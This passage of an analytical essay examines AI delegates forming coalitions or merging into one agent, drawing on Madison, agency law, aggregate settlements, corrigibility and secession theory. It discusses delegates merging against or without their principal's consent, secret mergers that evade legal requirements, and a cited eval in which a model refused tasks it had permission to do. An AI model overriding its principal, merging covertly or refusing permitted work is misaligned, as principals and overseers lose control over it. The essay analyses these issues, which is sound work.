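A 90% threshold would avoid both extremes. It would let the other 90 neighbours overrule the ten who demanded £60,000. But 11 delegates that bound themselves to vote together could block any decision and hold out as a group.

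## Madison's control of factions and cross-cutting divisions

To outvote everyone else, a bloc needs enough people with a reason to join it, and those people need a way to find one another and act together. In *The Federalist 10* (1787), a newspaper essay urging New York to accept the proposed United States constitution, James Madison argued that both would be difficult in a large country. Delegates would undermine his argument about finding one another and acting together, but leave his argument about having a reason to join mostly intact.

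### Why a large republic is safer

Madison defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, who share a passion or interest that conflicts with other people's rights or with the lasting interests of the community. His argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can remove the causes of faction. A government would have to abolish liberty, which would be worse than the disease, or give every citizen "the same opinions, the same passions, and the same interests". That is impossible while people think for themselves and own different amounts of property.
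2. A government can therefore only control the effects.
3. A minority faction can cause disruption, but the other voters can defeat it. A majority faction is more dangerous because it can oppress people by winning votes.
4. Conscience won't restrain a majority, since moral and religious motives weaken as more people join in.
5. Safety therefore requires either that a majority never share a harmful motive at the same time, or that it be unable to act on one.
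6. A large republic helps with both. It contains more interests, so a majority is less likely to share such a motive. If one does, its members will struggle "to discover their own strength, and to act in unison with each other".

The first half of step 6 is about variety. Suppose each person has an independent 40% chance of gaining from a scheme that harms the others. A majority gains 32% of the time in a village of five people, but only about 2% of the time in a town of 105. Delegates don't change which schemes their principals would gain from, so they leave this protection in place.

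The second half of Madison's argument depends on communication being slow and risky. In 1787 a debtor in Georgia couldn't easily find out how many debtors in New Hampshire would vote to cancel debts, but AI delegates could count them in seconds. Madison added that people with dishonest plans distrust each other more as their numbers grow. If each member of a plot has a 1% chance of exposing it, a plot of 1,000 people will almost certainly be exposed. If delegates could inspect each other and this cut the chance to 0.01%, the plot would stay secret about 90% of the time.

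Madison thought a pure democracy, in which citizens meet and govern in person, had no cure for faction, because meeting lets a majority organise. The United States was far too large for such a meeting, but it could hold one permanently if everyone had an AI delegate. Madison also hoped elected representatives would be wiser than their voters, though he admitted they might betray those voters. A personal delegate answers to one person and passes on that person's wishes unfiltered.

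A merger resembles the remedy in step 1 that Madison dismissed as impossible, giving all citizens the same interests. Citizens would still have different interests, but a merger can give the same goal to all the agents that act for them.

### Agents with wills of their own

In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison also proposed dividing the government itself. He argued that each department should have "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others or setting their pay. He also wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", so the members of each department should have the legal means and a personal motive to resist the other departments.

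Ana could apply this to her own affairs by having one agent negotiate, a second hold her money and sign contracts, and a third check what the other two had done. On Madison's principles, she should choose all three herself rather than let the negotiator hire its own auditor. The auditor's maker shouldn't be funded by a cut of her transactions, as Meta plans for Muse. The agents should also run on models from different developers, because three copies of one model are hardly independent of each other.

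Ambition is harder to copy in an AI agent. A judge who resists a president also protects the judge's own position. An auditing agent would care about its position only if somebody trained it to, and developers have good reasons not to build AI systems that guard their own power. Developers could instead reward the agent for finding breaches, but it might then block harmless deals. Madison similarly worried that a president with an absolute veto might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones.

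Ana's agents could also join forces. In the United States, parties have often given the president and a majority in Congress a common interest, and so less reason to check each other.

Another way to protect minorities is to create a power that doesn't depend on the people, such as a hereditary king. Madison thought this unsafe, because such a power might side with the majority or turn against everybody. The same objection applies to a superintelligent referee above the blocs. But Madison also predicted that if Rhode Island were left to itself, its majorities would be so oppressive that the factions responsible would soon call for a ruler independent of the people, because even strong factions couldn't be sure of staying strong. Delegates could make majorities as easy to organise across a continent as in Rhode Island. People might then create a singleton to protect themselves from the blocs.

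### When divisions cross

It also matters how a society's interests overlap. *Cross-cutting divisions* are lines of conflict that don't coincide, so that opponents on one issue are allies on another. Here Ana, Ben, Cara and two more neighbours vote on three proposals:

| | Lorry ban | New park | Night buses | Times on the winning side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
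| Cara | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Dev | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Ella | No | Yes | No | 1 |

Each proposal passes by three votes to two, and everyone wins at least once. The next table shows what happens if the divisions coincide:

| | Lorry ban | New park | Night buses | Times on the winning side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Ben | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Cara | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
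| Dev | No | No | No | 0 |
| Ella | No | No | No | 0 |

The same proposals pass by the same margins, but Dev and Ella never win.

American political scientists made such patterns central to the *pluralist* theory of democracy. In *The Governmental Process* (1951), David Truman stressed that people belong to several groups at once, so a group that makes extreme demands may divide its own members. Seymour Martin Lipset argued in *Political Man* (1960) that people with ties to both sides of a conflict tend to feel less strongly about it. Robert Dahl, in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), doubted that a single majority ever governs. He thought policy comes mostly from many minorities, whose alliances change with the issue.

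Lipset's effect might fade if delegates did all the bargaining. Ana may think better of Dev after they campaign for the park together, but she might never learn that their delegates had been allies.

In *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*, Miller (1992) worked out how the pattern of divisions affects who wins. If 60% of people hold the majority view on each of two issues and the divisions coincide, 40% of people lose on both. If the divisions are unrelated, only 16% do. People win 60% of the time on average either way, but cross-cutting divisions spread the wins more evenly. With ten unrelated issues split 60-40, only about one person in 9,500 would lose on all of them.

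### Why losers keep taking part

Miller argued in 1983 that the unstable majorities that accompany crossing divisions help keep a democracy together. People who lose on one issue may win on another, and they can hope to win on the same issue later, when the majority breaks up. Both prospects give them a reason to keep taking part instead of revolting.

Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, replies to Miller that if majorities were so unstable that any minority could win, the results would be arbitrary, and people would resent this more than they enjoyed their occasional victories. If the results instead stay near the centre of opinion, as Mackie thinks the evidence shows, minorities with extreme views will almost never get their way on the same issue.

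Alliances can also change without any such instability. In Mackie's example, five voters' views are arranged like the five dots on a die. The voter in the middle can form a majority with any two of the others, and all six of these possible majorities choose the middle position.

Disputes purely about dividing money are an exception, because theory still predicts unstable majorities in them. Delegates would have many such disputes, so Miller's hope of reversing a defeat might matter more to them than to ordinary voters. A permanent pact like the one Ana and Ben made against Cara would end that hope. The other reason to stay applies even when majorities are stable, but only if new alliances form on each issue.

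### Evidence from civil wars

The best statistical evidence on cross-cutting divisions concerns civil war, a much more violent kind of breakdown. *Horizontal Inequality, Crosscutting Cleavages, and Civil War* (Gubler and Selway, 2012) used data from more than 100 countries and found that civil wars were on average nearly twelve times less likely to begin in societies where class, region and religion all cut across ethnicity.

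They suggest that rebel leaders have trouble recruiting in such societies because potential fighters are less likely to identify with an ethnic cause, leaders have less social control over them, and members of the ethnic group communicate less with one another. Delegates would make communication easy, and binding commitments could replace social control, so only the first obstacle, which is about what people want, would clearly remain. Madison's argument can also be divided into obstacles that concern what people want and obstacles to acting together.

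An earlier study, *Cross-Cuttingness, Cleavage Structures and Civil War Onset* (Selway, 2010), found a less general effect. It used national opinion surveys to measure how closely people's religion matched their ethnicity. This measure was a significant predictor of civil war when combined with a country's level of ethnic division. Selway notes that the measure may mean little in countries such as Malaysia, where ethnicity and religion are almost inseparable. The surveys may also miss countries that have recently had a civil war, although many of the surveys are old enough to reduce this problem.

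These are correlations, and the influence may partly run the other way, since wars drive people out of mixed areas and make divisions coincide.

Cross-cutting divisions may not prevent smaller conflicts either. In *Crosscutting cleavages and ethno-communal violence*, Gubler, Selway and Varshney (2016) studied fighting between Muslims and Christians in Indonesia after President Suharto's fall. They argue that cross-cutting divisions should often make riots larger and more frequent. A riot needs much less organisation than a civil war. If delegates made it very easy to organise a bloc, the evidence on riots might be a better guide than the evidence on civil wars, though agents bargaining over parking is quite different from both.

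### Packages that cover every issue

Cross-cutting divisions protect people best when issues are decided one at a time. In the first table, the lorry ban and the park each have majority support. But Ben and Cara may dislike the park more than they want the ban, and Dev and Ella may dislike the ban more than they want the park. All four would then prefer a package that drops both proposals to one that includes both, and it would win by four votes to one.

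Anthony Downs called this a *coalition of minorities* in 1957. Miller proved that, with two issues, such a coalition can succeed only if most of the people who are in the majority on one issue and the minority on the other care more about the issue they are losing.

Trades like this can be good for people, because they get their way on what matters most to them. These trades can also be unstable. After dropping both proposals, the neighbours would vote three to two to bring back the park, then three to two to bring back the ban, and then four to one to drop both again.

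A binding package that covers every issue is more dangerous. Ana, Ben and Cara could agree to vote together on everything, for whatever suits the three of them best overall. Dev and Ella would then lose whenever the three voted against them, even on the park, where Ana agrees with them. The results could look like the second table even though the neighbours' opinions still matched the first.

Human politicians trade votes too, but they can keep track of only a limited number of deals. Twenty yes-or-no issues make 1,048,576 possible packages, and delegates could check them all. Miller found that adding issues tends to make a package covering all of them harder to agree on, but makes it more likely that some smaller package will succeed. Delegates that could search quickly and pay each other would find more packages of both kinds.

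Once a bloc has formed, its members may stay on the same side when new questions come up, and outsiders may form a rival bloc in response. People could end up in two permanent camps even if their opinions didn't divide that way. The dispute over the union with Britain had a similar effect in Northern Ireland, repeatedly overriding class divisions. The original reason for choosing a camp might also be trivial. Madison observed that "the most frivolous and fanciful distinctions" have been enough to start violent conflicts, and Ana's delegate might choose her camp because it offered cheaper parking.

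### When delegates think alike

Variety could also shrink because delegates resemble each other. Krier expects a wide range of specialised agents but accepts that many may descend from "a few common foundational ancestors".

Even models from rival companies can give similar answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to a river or a weaver.

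Models that write similar metaphors can still serve people with opposed interests. Ana wants a quieter street whether or not Dev's delegate runs on the same model as hers. The similarity matters more when principals haven't said what they want. Few people have a view on every local by-law, and if their delegates decide the rest, a model's own leanings could become a motive shared by millions.

Suppose that five models each serve 21 of the town's 105 people, and that nobody has a firm opinion about the harmful scheme. Each model has an independent 40% chance of leaning towards the scheme, and all its delegates vote the way it leans. The chance of a majority for the scheme is then 32%, the same as in the village of five. Delegates could avoid this by abstaining whenever they didn't know what their principals thought, but very few people would then decide many votes.

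### Many small alliances

Easier coordination also helps people who now lose because they can't organise. One of Krier's flash coalitions, for example, could unite 10,000 residents against a polluting factory, even though most of them would never have met. The obstacles that Madison relied on make it harder for people to unite whether their reasons are good or bad.

Ana's delegate might join fifty temporary alliances for her, each with different partners. Delegates would then increase the number of cross-cutting divisions, and Ana would be reluctant to crush an opponent on one issue who was her ally on six others.

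Some experimental evidence supports this. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) ran ten simulations with 30 language-model agents each. An agent could act alone or join a group under a leader and share its running costs, but the leader could also take money from members. Several groups repeatedly formed, but none of these arrangements lasted. Agents moved towards larger groups to save money, leaders exploited them, and members left to join or start other groups. Leaders running on one model exploited members more than those running on another.

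However, the rules always let members leave after a fixed number of rounds, so no agent could permanently give up its right to leave. Real delegates might do so if paid enough, and a permanent bloc could pay more for Ana's vote than a temporary alliance could, because it could use her vote on every issue. A law could limit each alliance to one issue and a fixed term, but it wouldn't stop delegates that had secretly adopted a common goal, because they would vote together without needing an agreement.

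## Whether a loyal delegate may merge its principal's interests with others'

Perhaps a loyal delegate would never adopt a common goal with others in the first place. It depends on what loyalty requires.

Suppose Ana can expect a score of 50 if her delegate stays independent. If it merges with others, there is a 90% chance that the merged agent serves her well and she gets 66. In the other 10% of cases, the other members would gain so much from sacrificing her interests that the merged agent does so, and she gets 6. Her expected score from merging is 0.9 × 66 + 0.1 × 6 = 60. If her scores already reflect how much she dislikes risk, the merger is a good bet by her own standards.

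### Three ideas of loyalty

If loyalty means *maximising Ana's expected benefit*, her delegate will merge. It doesn't need to ask her first, and an objection from her matters only if it shows that the delegate has misjudged her scores. She might, for example, value having her own agent at more than 10.

If loyalty means *never acting against Ana*, the delegate will refuse to merge, because it would be helping to create an agent that may sacrifice her. It can't excuse itself by arguing that signing is good for her and that any later harm is the successor's doing, because then any delegate could escape its duties by building a replacement that lacked them. Taken strictly, though, this definition also rules out most long contracts, since even renting out the driveway for a year could turn out badly. But Ana would still have a delegate looking for the best way out of a bad rental, whereas in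 a bad merger the agent she would have asked for help is the one harming her.

If loyalty means *staying under Ana's direction*, the delegate will explain the offer and let her decide. But if she says yes, obeying her now will prevent her from directing it later.

| Loyalty means | Ana hasn't decided | Ana says no | Ana says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising her expected benefit | Merge | Merge, unless her refusal changes the estimate | Merge |
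| Never acting against her | Stay separate | Stay separate | Stay separate |
| Staying under her direction | Ask her | Stay separate | Unclear |

### What the law expects of human agents

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main US legal rules for people who act on another's behalf. An agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit and remain "subject to the principal's control", so a good result doesn't excuse ignoring instructions. The agent also mustn't deal with the principal on behalf of an adverse party, or use the principal's confidential information for anyone else's purposes.

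The principal can waive these duties, but only if the agent acts in good faith, deals fairly and discloses every fact that could reasonably affect the decision. The consent must also concern a specific transaction, or a type of transaction that both could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. Ana could therefore let her delegate act for Ben as well when she and Ben agree a price for the driveway. It is much harder to see how she could consent to whatever a merged agent might decide over the next thirty years.

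Two or more people can appoint one agent to act for them in the same matter, and a shared representative fits that description well. A jointly built successor looks more like a *subagent*, someone an agent appoints to do part of its job. An agent needs authority to appoint a subagent and stays responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. But a delegate that has handed over all its resources can do little about a successor that misbehaves. Tomašev and colleagues add that small misunderstandings can spread down a chain of AI agents if each one carries out its instructions without question. They want agents to recognise when an instruction is ambiguous enough to check with a person.

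A principal can also dismiss an agent at any time, even after promising not to, though the principal may then owe compensation. The main exception is a *power given as security*. For example, a borrower might give a lender the power to sell a car if the payments stop, and the borrower can't simply withdraw it. The founders of a merger could try something similar by taking control of Ana's savings as security for her promises to the other members. But such a power is held for the benefit of its holder or a third party, so the merged agent would be more like Ana's creditor than her delegate.

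### One settlement for many clients

The closest legal parallel to a merger is a single sum offered to settle the claims of many people represented by one lawyer. According to New York Legal Ethics' *Disaggregating the Aggregate Settlement Rule*, the rule for such cases exists to stop lawyers from sacrificing one client to benefit another. Every client must agree in writing, after learning what all the claims are and what each person will get.

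Morgan (2011), in *Client Representation vs. Case Administration*, illustrates the danger with an imaginary lawyer, Danny Desperate, who has five unrelated clients with claims against a power company. Desperate wants a $350,000 holiday house and takes 35% of whatever his clients win, so he settles all five cases for a total of $1 million. He then divides the money according to how little he can persuade each client to accept. Every dollar for one client could have gone to another, so he can't give any of them honest advice.

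Clients can't get around the rule by agreeing in advance to accept a majority decision. In *Hayes v. Eagle-Picher*, a 1975 case that Morgan describes, 18 people with asbestos claims had made such an agreement. The day before the trial, the company offered $155,000 to settle all their claims, and they voted 13 to 5 to accept. The appeal court ruled that the vote didn't bind the five who opposed it, because clients must be able to refuse a settlement once they know its terms. In a later case, more than 200 investors had let a small committee settle for all of them, and the court disqualified their law firm. The New York City Bar's *Aggregate Settlements* (2009) concludes that informed consent to such a waiver is "virtually a contradiction in terms", because nobody can explain the risks of an offer that doesn't exist yet.

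By this standard, Ana's signature on the founding terms wouldn't bind her in the one case out of ten. The merged agent would have to describe the sacrifice to her and ask for her consent again, and she would refuse. An agent that had to do this for every member would really be a shared representative. Even Krier's bargaining club might fail the lawyers' test, because the homeowners state their minimum prices before they know the final offer. Letting them reject that offer would fix this.

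Such strict rules can also hurt the people they protect. In another of Morgan's examples, a storm leaves a city of 50,000 without electricity for more than a week, and all the residents hire the same lawyer. The power company will probably pay only for a deal that ends every case. If it offers $1 million, each resident could get $20, but one insists on $20,000. Another deserves extra because he has a secret illness and it was dangerous for him to be without a fridge for his medicine. The rules might require the lawyer to tell the whole city about his illness.

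For reasons like these, the American Law Institute has proposed letting a vote bind all the clients even when it isn't unanimous. Morgan sympathises but thinks the proposal protects clients too little. Lawyers on both sides earn more or save trouble by settling in bulk, and judges like to clear their backlogs. Only the clients have a strong interest in individual attention, and they don't write the rules. Developers that profit from cheap, standard deals between delegates would have a similar bias.

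Personal delegates would make it much easier to ask 50,000 people for their consent, but one person could still hold out. In class actions, a judge's approval replaces each member's consent, and the lawyer owes duties to the class as a whole. A court could review a merged agent's decisions in the same way, but Ana would then share an agent that represents the group and have none that represents only her.

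### Who owes loyalty when the agent is software?

These rules don't yet bind AI agents, and *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that fiduciary duty doesn't extend to conversational AI. Many scholars would place the duty on the companies behind the software. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, argues that an AI system can create such a duty by winning a user's trust, and that the company deploying it should be responsible. A brief from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, proposes a duty of loyalty for both the company that trained the model and the one that offers it to users.

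Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that good results don't excuse a conflict of interest. A trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture she personally profits from has broken her duty even if the venture succeeds, because nobody can rely on a judgement that serves two interests. Lange would require a developer to eliminate a conflict if possible, to keep it from affecting decisions if not, and to stop the activity if neither works.

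Lange is mainly concerned with companies that want to keep users engaged, and leaves conflicts between users for later work, but applying the test to a merger gives a fairly clear result. The merged agent can't eliminate the conflict between Ana and the others, because its job is to weigh their interests against each other. Fixed shares could neutralise the conflict over money, but not over decisions that can't be divided. The agent would have to stop acting for her on those decisions.

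The same reasoning points to a problem that could arise long before any merger. If one company supplies both Ana's delegate and Ben's, it is on both sides of every deal between them. Lawyers in the same firm generally can't represent opposing sides without the clients' consent. It is an open question whether two copies of one model are more like two lawyers in a firm or one lawyer with two clients. A strict answer would require a company with ten million delegates to make a lot of disclosures.

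Scholars disagree less about what the agents themselves should do. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) proposes training them to be loyal to the principal except where this would break the law. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests making them uncertain about their principal's goals, so that they ask more often. But agents can be too cautious. In Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals*, a test with 47 scenarios, a model turned down tasks it had permission to do. Kolt (2026) warns that enforcement could also be difficult, because agents act very fast and make decisions that people can't interpret.

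### Can Ana give away her right to an agent?

Ana can easily understand a 10% chance of scoring 6, but she will find it much harder to imagine what a 6 would be like. It might mean losing her home, or waiting longer for an operation because the merged agent decides that someone else needs one more. Her delegate could describe examples, but a very persuasive delegate that recommends merging could probably get almost anyone to agree. She would be safer with a second opinion from an adviser that runs on a different model and has no stake in the merger.

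The short story *April 15, 2040* shows how little a person might contribute to a deal negotiated by AI assistants. A taxpayer's assistant recommends a deal in which people stop evading tax, the authorities forgive past fraud and Congress keeps rates reasonable. It takes effect if 90% of taxpayers in each bracket sign. The assistants have already done most of the negotiating by the time the taxpayer agrees, though he first asks some sensible questions, such as whether he could be one of the 10% who don't sign.

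Even if Ana fully understood the merger, some philosophers would deny that she could make a binding promise to give up her independence. Thomas Hobbes thought people could make such a promise. In *Leviathan* (1651), people escape a war of all against all by authorising a ruler who can "reduce all their wills, by plurality of voices, unto one will". Since each subject has authorised everything the ruler does, none can accuse the ruler of injustice. On this view, Ana would have authorised her own sacrifice. Hobbes did think that nobody could give up the right to resist an attack on their life, but by then Ana would have given up most of her means of resisting. His argument is also much stronger for people who would otherwise be at war than for Ana, who can expect a comfortable 50 by herself.

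Jean-Jacques Rousseau replied in *The Social Contract* (1762) that people can transfer their power to someone else but not their will. A people may want what its ruler wants today, but it can't promise "What he wills tomorrow, I too shall will". The court in *Hayes* made a similar point about clients and future settlements. Rousseau did accept some kinds of union. In his own social contract, each person gives all their rights to the community, which he thought was safe because the terms were the same for everyone and the citizens went on making the laws together. A merged agent that gives rich members more weight and never consults anyone again meets neither condition.

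John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law shouldn't enforce a contract in which someone sells themselves into slavery. We normally respect people's choices because we value their freedom, but this choice would end that freedom, and nobody can claim a right to be "free not to be free". Mill also doubted that any contract should be irrevocable unless it concerned money or something worth money. That suggests letting Ana pool her parking income, but not her say over her home or medical care. Pooling the income would be much like shareholders accepting that a majority can outvote them.

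One objection to Mill is that people often make irreversible choices, such as having children or donating a kidney, and a ban on merging would deprive Ana of 10 points that she wants. But parents and donors can still make their next decision for themselves. Besides protecting Ana from her own mistakes, a ban would protect everyone from pressure to merge. When blocs reward the first to join, each person who signs puts pressure on the rest, and a ban on signing away one's agent would remove the fear of being last. Democracies forbid people to sell their votes partly for a similar reason.

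### Delegates with an off switch

AI researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes building agents whose only goal is to keep their principals in control in this way. Such an agent would "shut itself down without protest when asked" and favour actions that are easy to reverse. In one example, an agent prefers to save resources when it is unsure, because its principal can use them later but can't recover them once they are spent. By the same logic, the agent would be slow to merge, since Ana could still join a merger next year but might never be able to leave it.

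Dai argues in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that a corrigible AI seemingly can't merge with one that isn't corrigible, or isn't "corrigible in the same way". If Ana could switch off the merged agent, she would also have power over the other AI. Otherwise, her delegate would have given up the control it was supposed to preserve.

Two corrigible delegates would have the same difficulty, because Ana's delegate answers to Ana and Ben's to Ben. Suppose forty such delegates merged, and each principal had a 1% chance each year of wanting to stop the merged agent. If any one principal could stop it, it would have a 33% chance of being shut down each year, and few people would entrust their savings to it. If all forty had to agree, it would almost never be stopped, and certainly not to save one principal at the expense of the other 39.

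Corrigibility is therefore an obstacle to merging that comes from the delegates' design rather than their principals' values. But Dai raised this as a problem for AI safety, because if coordination is a large part of what makes AIs competitive, corrigible AIs may lose to AIs that can make binding commitments.

How much Ana would suffer depends on what she would lose. Suppose separate delegates increase their principals' wealth by 5% a year and merged ones by 6%. After fifty years, members of the merger would have about 60% more than Ana for every pound they started with, but she would still be about eleven times as rich as before. She could accept that if courts protected her property, although the others could outbid her for land. Her disadvantage would be much more serious if the merged agent could simply take what she owned, or if people abandoned corrigible delegates because those delegates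 got worse deals.

### Binding promises without a merger

Readers of *April 15, 2040* discussed how a delegate might make reliable promises and still obey its principal. The assistant in the story can't do both, because it has to promise never to break the tax deal, "not even if you order me to". But the promise covers only that deal, and the user can presumably still direct the assistant on everything else.

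One reader suggested *escrow*, in which a simple device holds resources and releases them only under agreed conditions. Ana could deposit £600 that would go to Ben if she stopped renting him the space after he had installed his charger. Her delegate would still obey her if she told it to cancel, but she would lose the deposit, so Ben could safely install the charger. However, escrow ties up money and works only when the device can detect whether someone has broken the deal. The same reader suggested very short commitments, lasting just long enough to complete a purchase.

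Another proposal would let the people behind a deal override their delegates if they all agreed. That would help if an agent made a mistake that harmed everybody. It wouldn't help Ana in the one case out of ten, because the other members gain from her loss and would refuse.

Ordinary contract law may be the best answer, because it binds Ana instead of her delegate. Ben doesn't need Ana's delegate to defy her if a court will hold her liable for breaking her word. A reader who favoured agents that obey their users within the law acknowledged that this could give a lot of power to whoever makes the law. Contract law also requires a court strong enough to enforce the deal, which may not exist between the last two blocs.

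Tewolde and colleagues' games give some reason to think that enforceable contracts could replace much of what a merger offers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that reliable promises can leave people with no recourse when the stakes are high and can make extortion easier. But a narrow promise risks less than a merger, which puts everything at stake at once.

Governments could also remove the disadvantage by requiring every delegate to stay under its principal's control. But countries or companies that ignored the requirement would have an advantage, and some delegates might merge in secret. A delegate that cared only about Ana's expected score would compare the 10 points it could gain with the risk of punishment. If she would lose 50 points when it was caught, the authorities would have to catch more than one secret merger in five to deter it. A delegate that saw its duty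 as staying under her direction would ask her before breaking the law.

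## Leaving a merged agent: exit, secession and reversibility

Ana might be more willing to join a merger if she could leave it later, but a right to leave can undo what made the merger worthwhile. If she can withdraw her driveway whenever she likes, Ben's charger is as risky an investment as it was when they only traded, and the members will want contracts and guards again. If she can't, the merged agent doesn't need to keep her satisfied, and her consent may no longer matter after she signs the founding terms.

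Leaving without penalty does the most damage when members who leave keep the benefits. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) models four countries that can cut pollution together. When there is no penalty for leaving, the coalition always ends up with only two members, because a country that leaves still benefits from the others' cuts. With a large enough penalty, such as a damaged reputation, all four stay. Three are then better off, and the fourth is no worse off.

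An agreement is sturdier if it ends for everyone when one member pulls out. *Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig 2026) proves, for a model where agreements work this way, that an agreement covering everyone will last once the players reach it, even if any of them could end it alone. Anyone who stood to gain by ending it would have refused to sign. But the model assumes that payoffs depend only on which agreements are in force, and that each coalition acts for its members' joint benefit. Nothing can happen after signing to make a member regret it, so the proof doesn't cover the situations in which Ana wants a right to leave.

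Heitzig also thinks free exit is the natural default for software agents, because any of them can stop carrying out an agreement unless some outside mechanism prevents it. This is true of a coalition, where Ana's delegate still controls her money. But once the delegate has handed the money to a jointly built successor, it can't get the money back just by ceasing to cooperate.

### Exit and voice

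The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the standard account of what members do when an organisation starts to serve them badly. Hirschman distinguished *exit* (leaving) from *voice* (complaining or pressing for change from inside). Loyalty makes people try voice for longer before they leave.

Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railway stayed inefficient despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railway lost the people who would have complained loudest. Losing their fares put little pressure on the railway because the government covered its losses. Exit therefore improves an organisation only if the organisation suffers when people leave, and easy exit can weaken voice. But complaints carry more weight when the person making them could credibly leave.

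In a merger of forty delegates, the members with the most resources would usually have the best alternatives, so they would leave first and those with the least bargaining power would remain. Voice may also achieve less with a merged agent than with a railway. If the agent's goal gives Ana's interests a fixed weight, her complaint can correct a mistake about what she wants but can't increase that weight.

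### The case for a limited right to secede

Political philosophers have debated a similar problem with *secession*, when part of a state breaks away to form a new one. The Soviet constitution guaranteed a right to secede, while the American one doesn't. In *Constitutionalism and Secession* (1991), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued against putting such a right in a constitution, though he accepted that secession is sometimes justified.

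As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* explains, Sunstein thinks a constitution should encourage people to argue about principles and accept the results. If a minority can leave whenever it loses a vote, it has less reason to persuade anyone. It can also, in effect, veto the majority's decisions by threatening to leave. Ana could do the same to a merged agent by threatening to withdraw her driveway once the other members depended on it.

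The philosopher Allen Buchanan replied that a constitution can make secession difficult without forbidding it. It could require more than a simple majority and impose a waiting period, which would discourage hasty exits and bluffs. Ethiopia's constitution contains a right to secede of this kind. Buchanan added that some unions might never form without a way out, because nobody can be sure beforehand how well they will work. Ana can't be sure how well a merger will work before it happens either.

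Buchanan's moral theory is stricter, allowing a group to secede without the state's agreement only as a last resort against serious injustice, such as large-scale human rights violations, unjust annexation or repeated breaches of an agreement to let the group govern itself. This gives states a reason to behave well, since a just state can't lose territory this way. A similar rule would let Ana leave if the merged agent broke the founding terms. But it wouldn't protect her in the one case out of ten in which the agent sacrifices her interests, because the agent may be following those terms.

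Christopher Wellman would allow a region to secede even if it has suffered no injustice, provided a majority there wants to and both the new state and the old one could still function. This could let rich regions abandon poor ones, just as a member with 80 units might leave one with 20. Wellman compares this to divorce, in which the richer spouse may leave but still owes support. The encyclopedia objects that courts can make a former spouse pay, but nobody can reliably make a new country pay.

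Leaving the terms of exit vague seems to be the worst choice. *From Catalonia to California* (Ginsburg and Versteeg, 2019) examined how constitutions treated secession between 1789 and 2015. Where the constitution was ambiguous, secessionist movements could attract support, but there was more violence and the movements were no more likely to succeed. This may partly be because countries that already have bitter disputes find it harder to agree on a clear rule. Still, the founders of a merger would be wise to settle the terms of exit before anyone wants to leave.

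### What Ana would need in order to leave

A legal right to leave is of little use to Ana unless she also has a share of the assets, a way to divide what the merged agent has learned, a working delegate and somebody who can enforce the terms.

The merged agent can easily return her driveway, but it is harder to decide how much of a charging station belongs to her if the agent built it with forty people's money. The founding terms could set a cash price for each member's share. But if the pool then lost value, everyone would want to leave at that price before the money ran out, as depositors do in a bank run.

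Ana can take her property back when she leaves the merged agent, but she may never recover her private information. If the agent trained a neural network on everyone's records together, nobody may be able to remove hers cleanly without retraining the network. And if the agent keeps what it learned, it can bargain with her new delegate using the fact that she would accept £3 a day for her driveway.

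Ana's old delegate might be years out of date by then. The merged agent could send it regular updates about her affairs, but the delegate would also need to keep up with other agents' abilities. Otherwise, she would leave a very capable agent and immediately have to negotiate with it through a much weaker one.

The merged agent's authority to act for Ana must also end at a definite moment. *Synergetic Autonomous Intelligence* (2026) proposes a contract for groups of AI agents that sets out in advance how members leave, hand over their duties and receive compensation. After a valid exit, the system rejects any old command that arrives late, so the group couldn't sell Ana's car with an instruction it had issued the week before the exit. According to the paper, such a contract doesn't guarantee a fair or stable arrangement.

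Somebody then has to make the merged agent comply. If no outside court is strong enough, the members could keep some of their resources out of the pool from the start. In the earlier example of joint production, pooling 100 units produced another 10. If the members held back 20 of those 100 units and the gain shrank in proportion, they would produce only 8 extra units, but the agent couldn't withhold the 20 they had kept.

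How hard it is to leave a union depends heavily on what its members kept. Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union lets a member state leave for any reason. Once it gives notice, it has two years to negotiate terms, and if there is no deal by then, it leaves without one unless every member agrees to an extension. Britain gave notice in March 2017, left in January 2020 after three extensions, and followed most EU rules until the end of that year. Leaving was difficult even though Britain had kept its own government, courts, army and currency. Someone whose delegate had handed over everything to a merged agent would start from a much weaker position.

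The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that a country can also withdraw its Article 50 notice without the other members' permission, as long as it hasn't yet left. But the two-year deadline favours the remaining members if leaving without a deal would hurt the departing country more than it would hurt them.

In a company *demerger*, part of a business becomes a separate company. eBay bought PayPal in 2002 and spun it off in 2015, giving eBay shareholders one PayPal share for each eBay share they held. Businesses that separate often keep using their former parent's computer systems until their own are ready. A merged agent could similarly have to run Ana's affairs for a few months while her new delegate learned the job. But eBay's board decided on the separation, and PayPal couldn't have left on its own, so a demerger is a better model for how to divide a merged agent than for a right to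 leave one.

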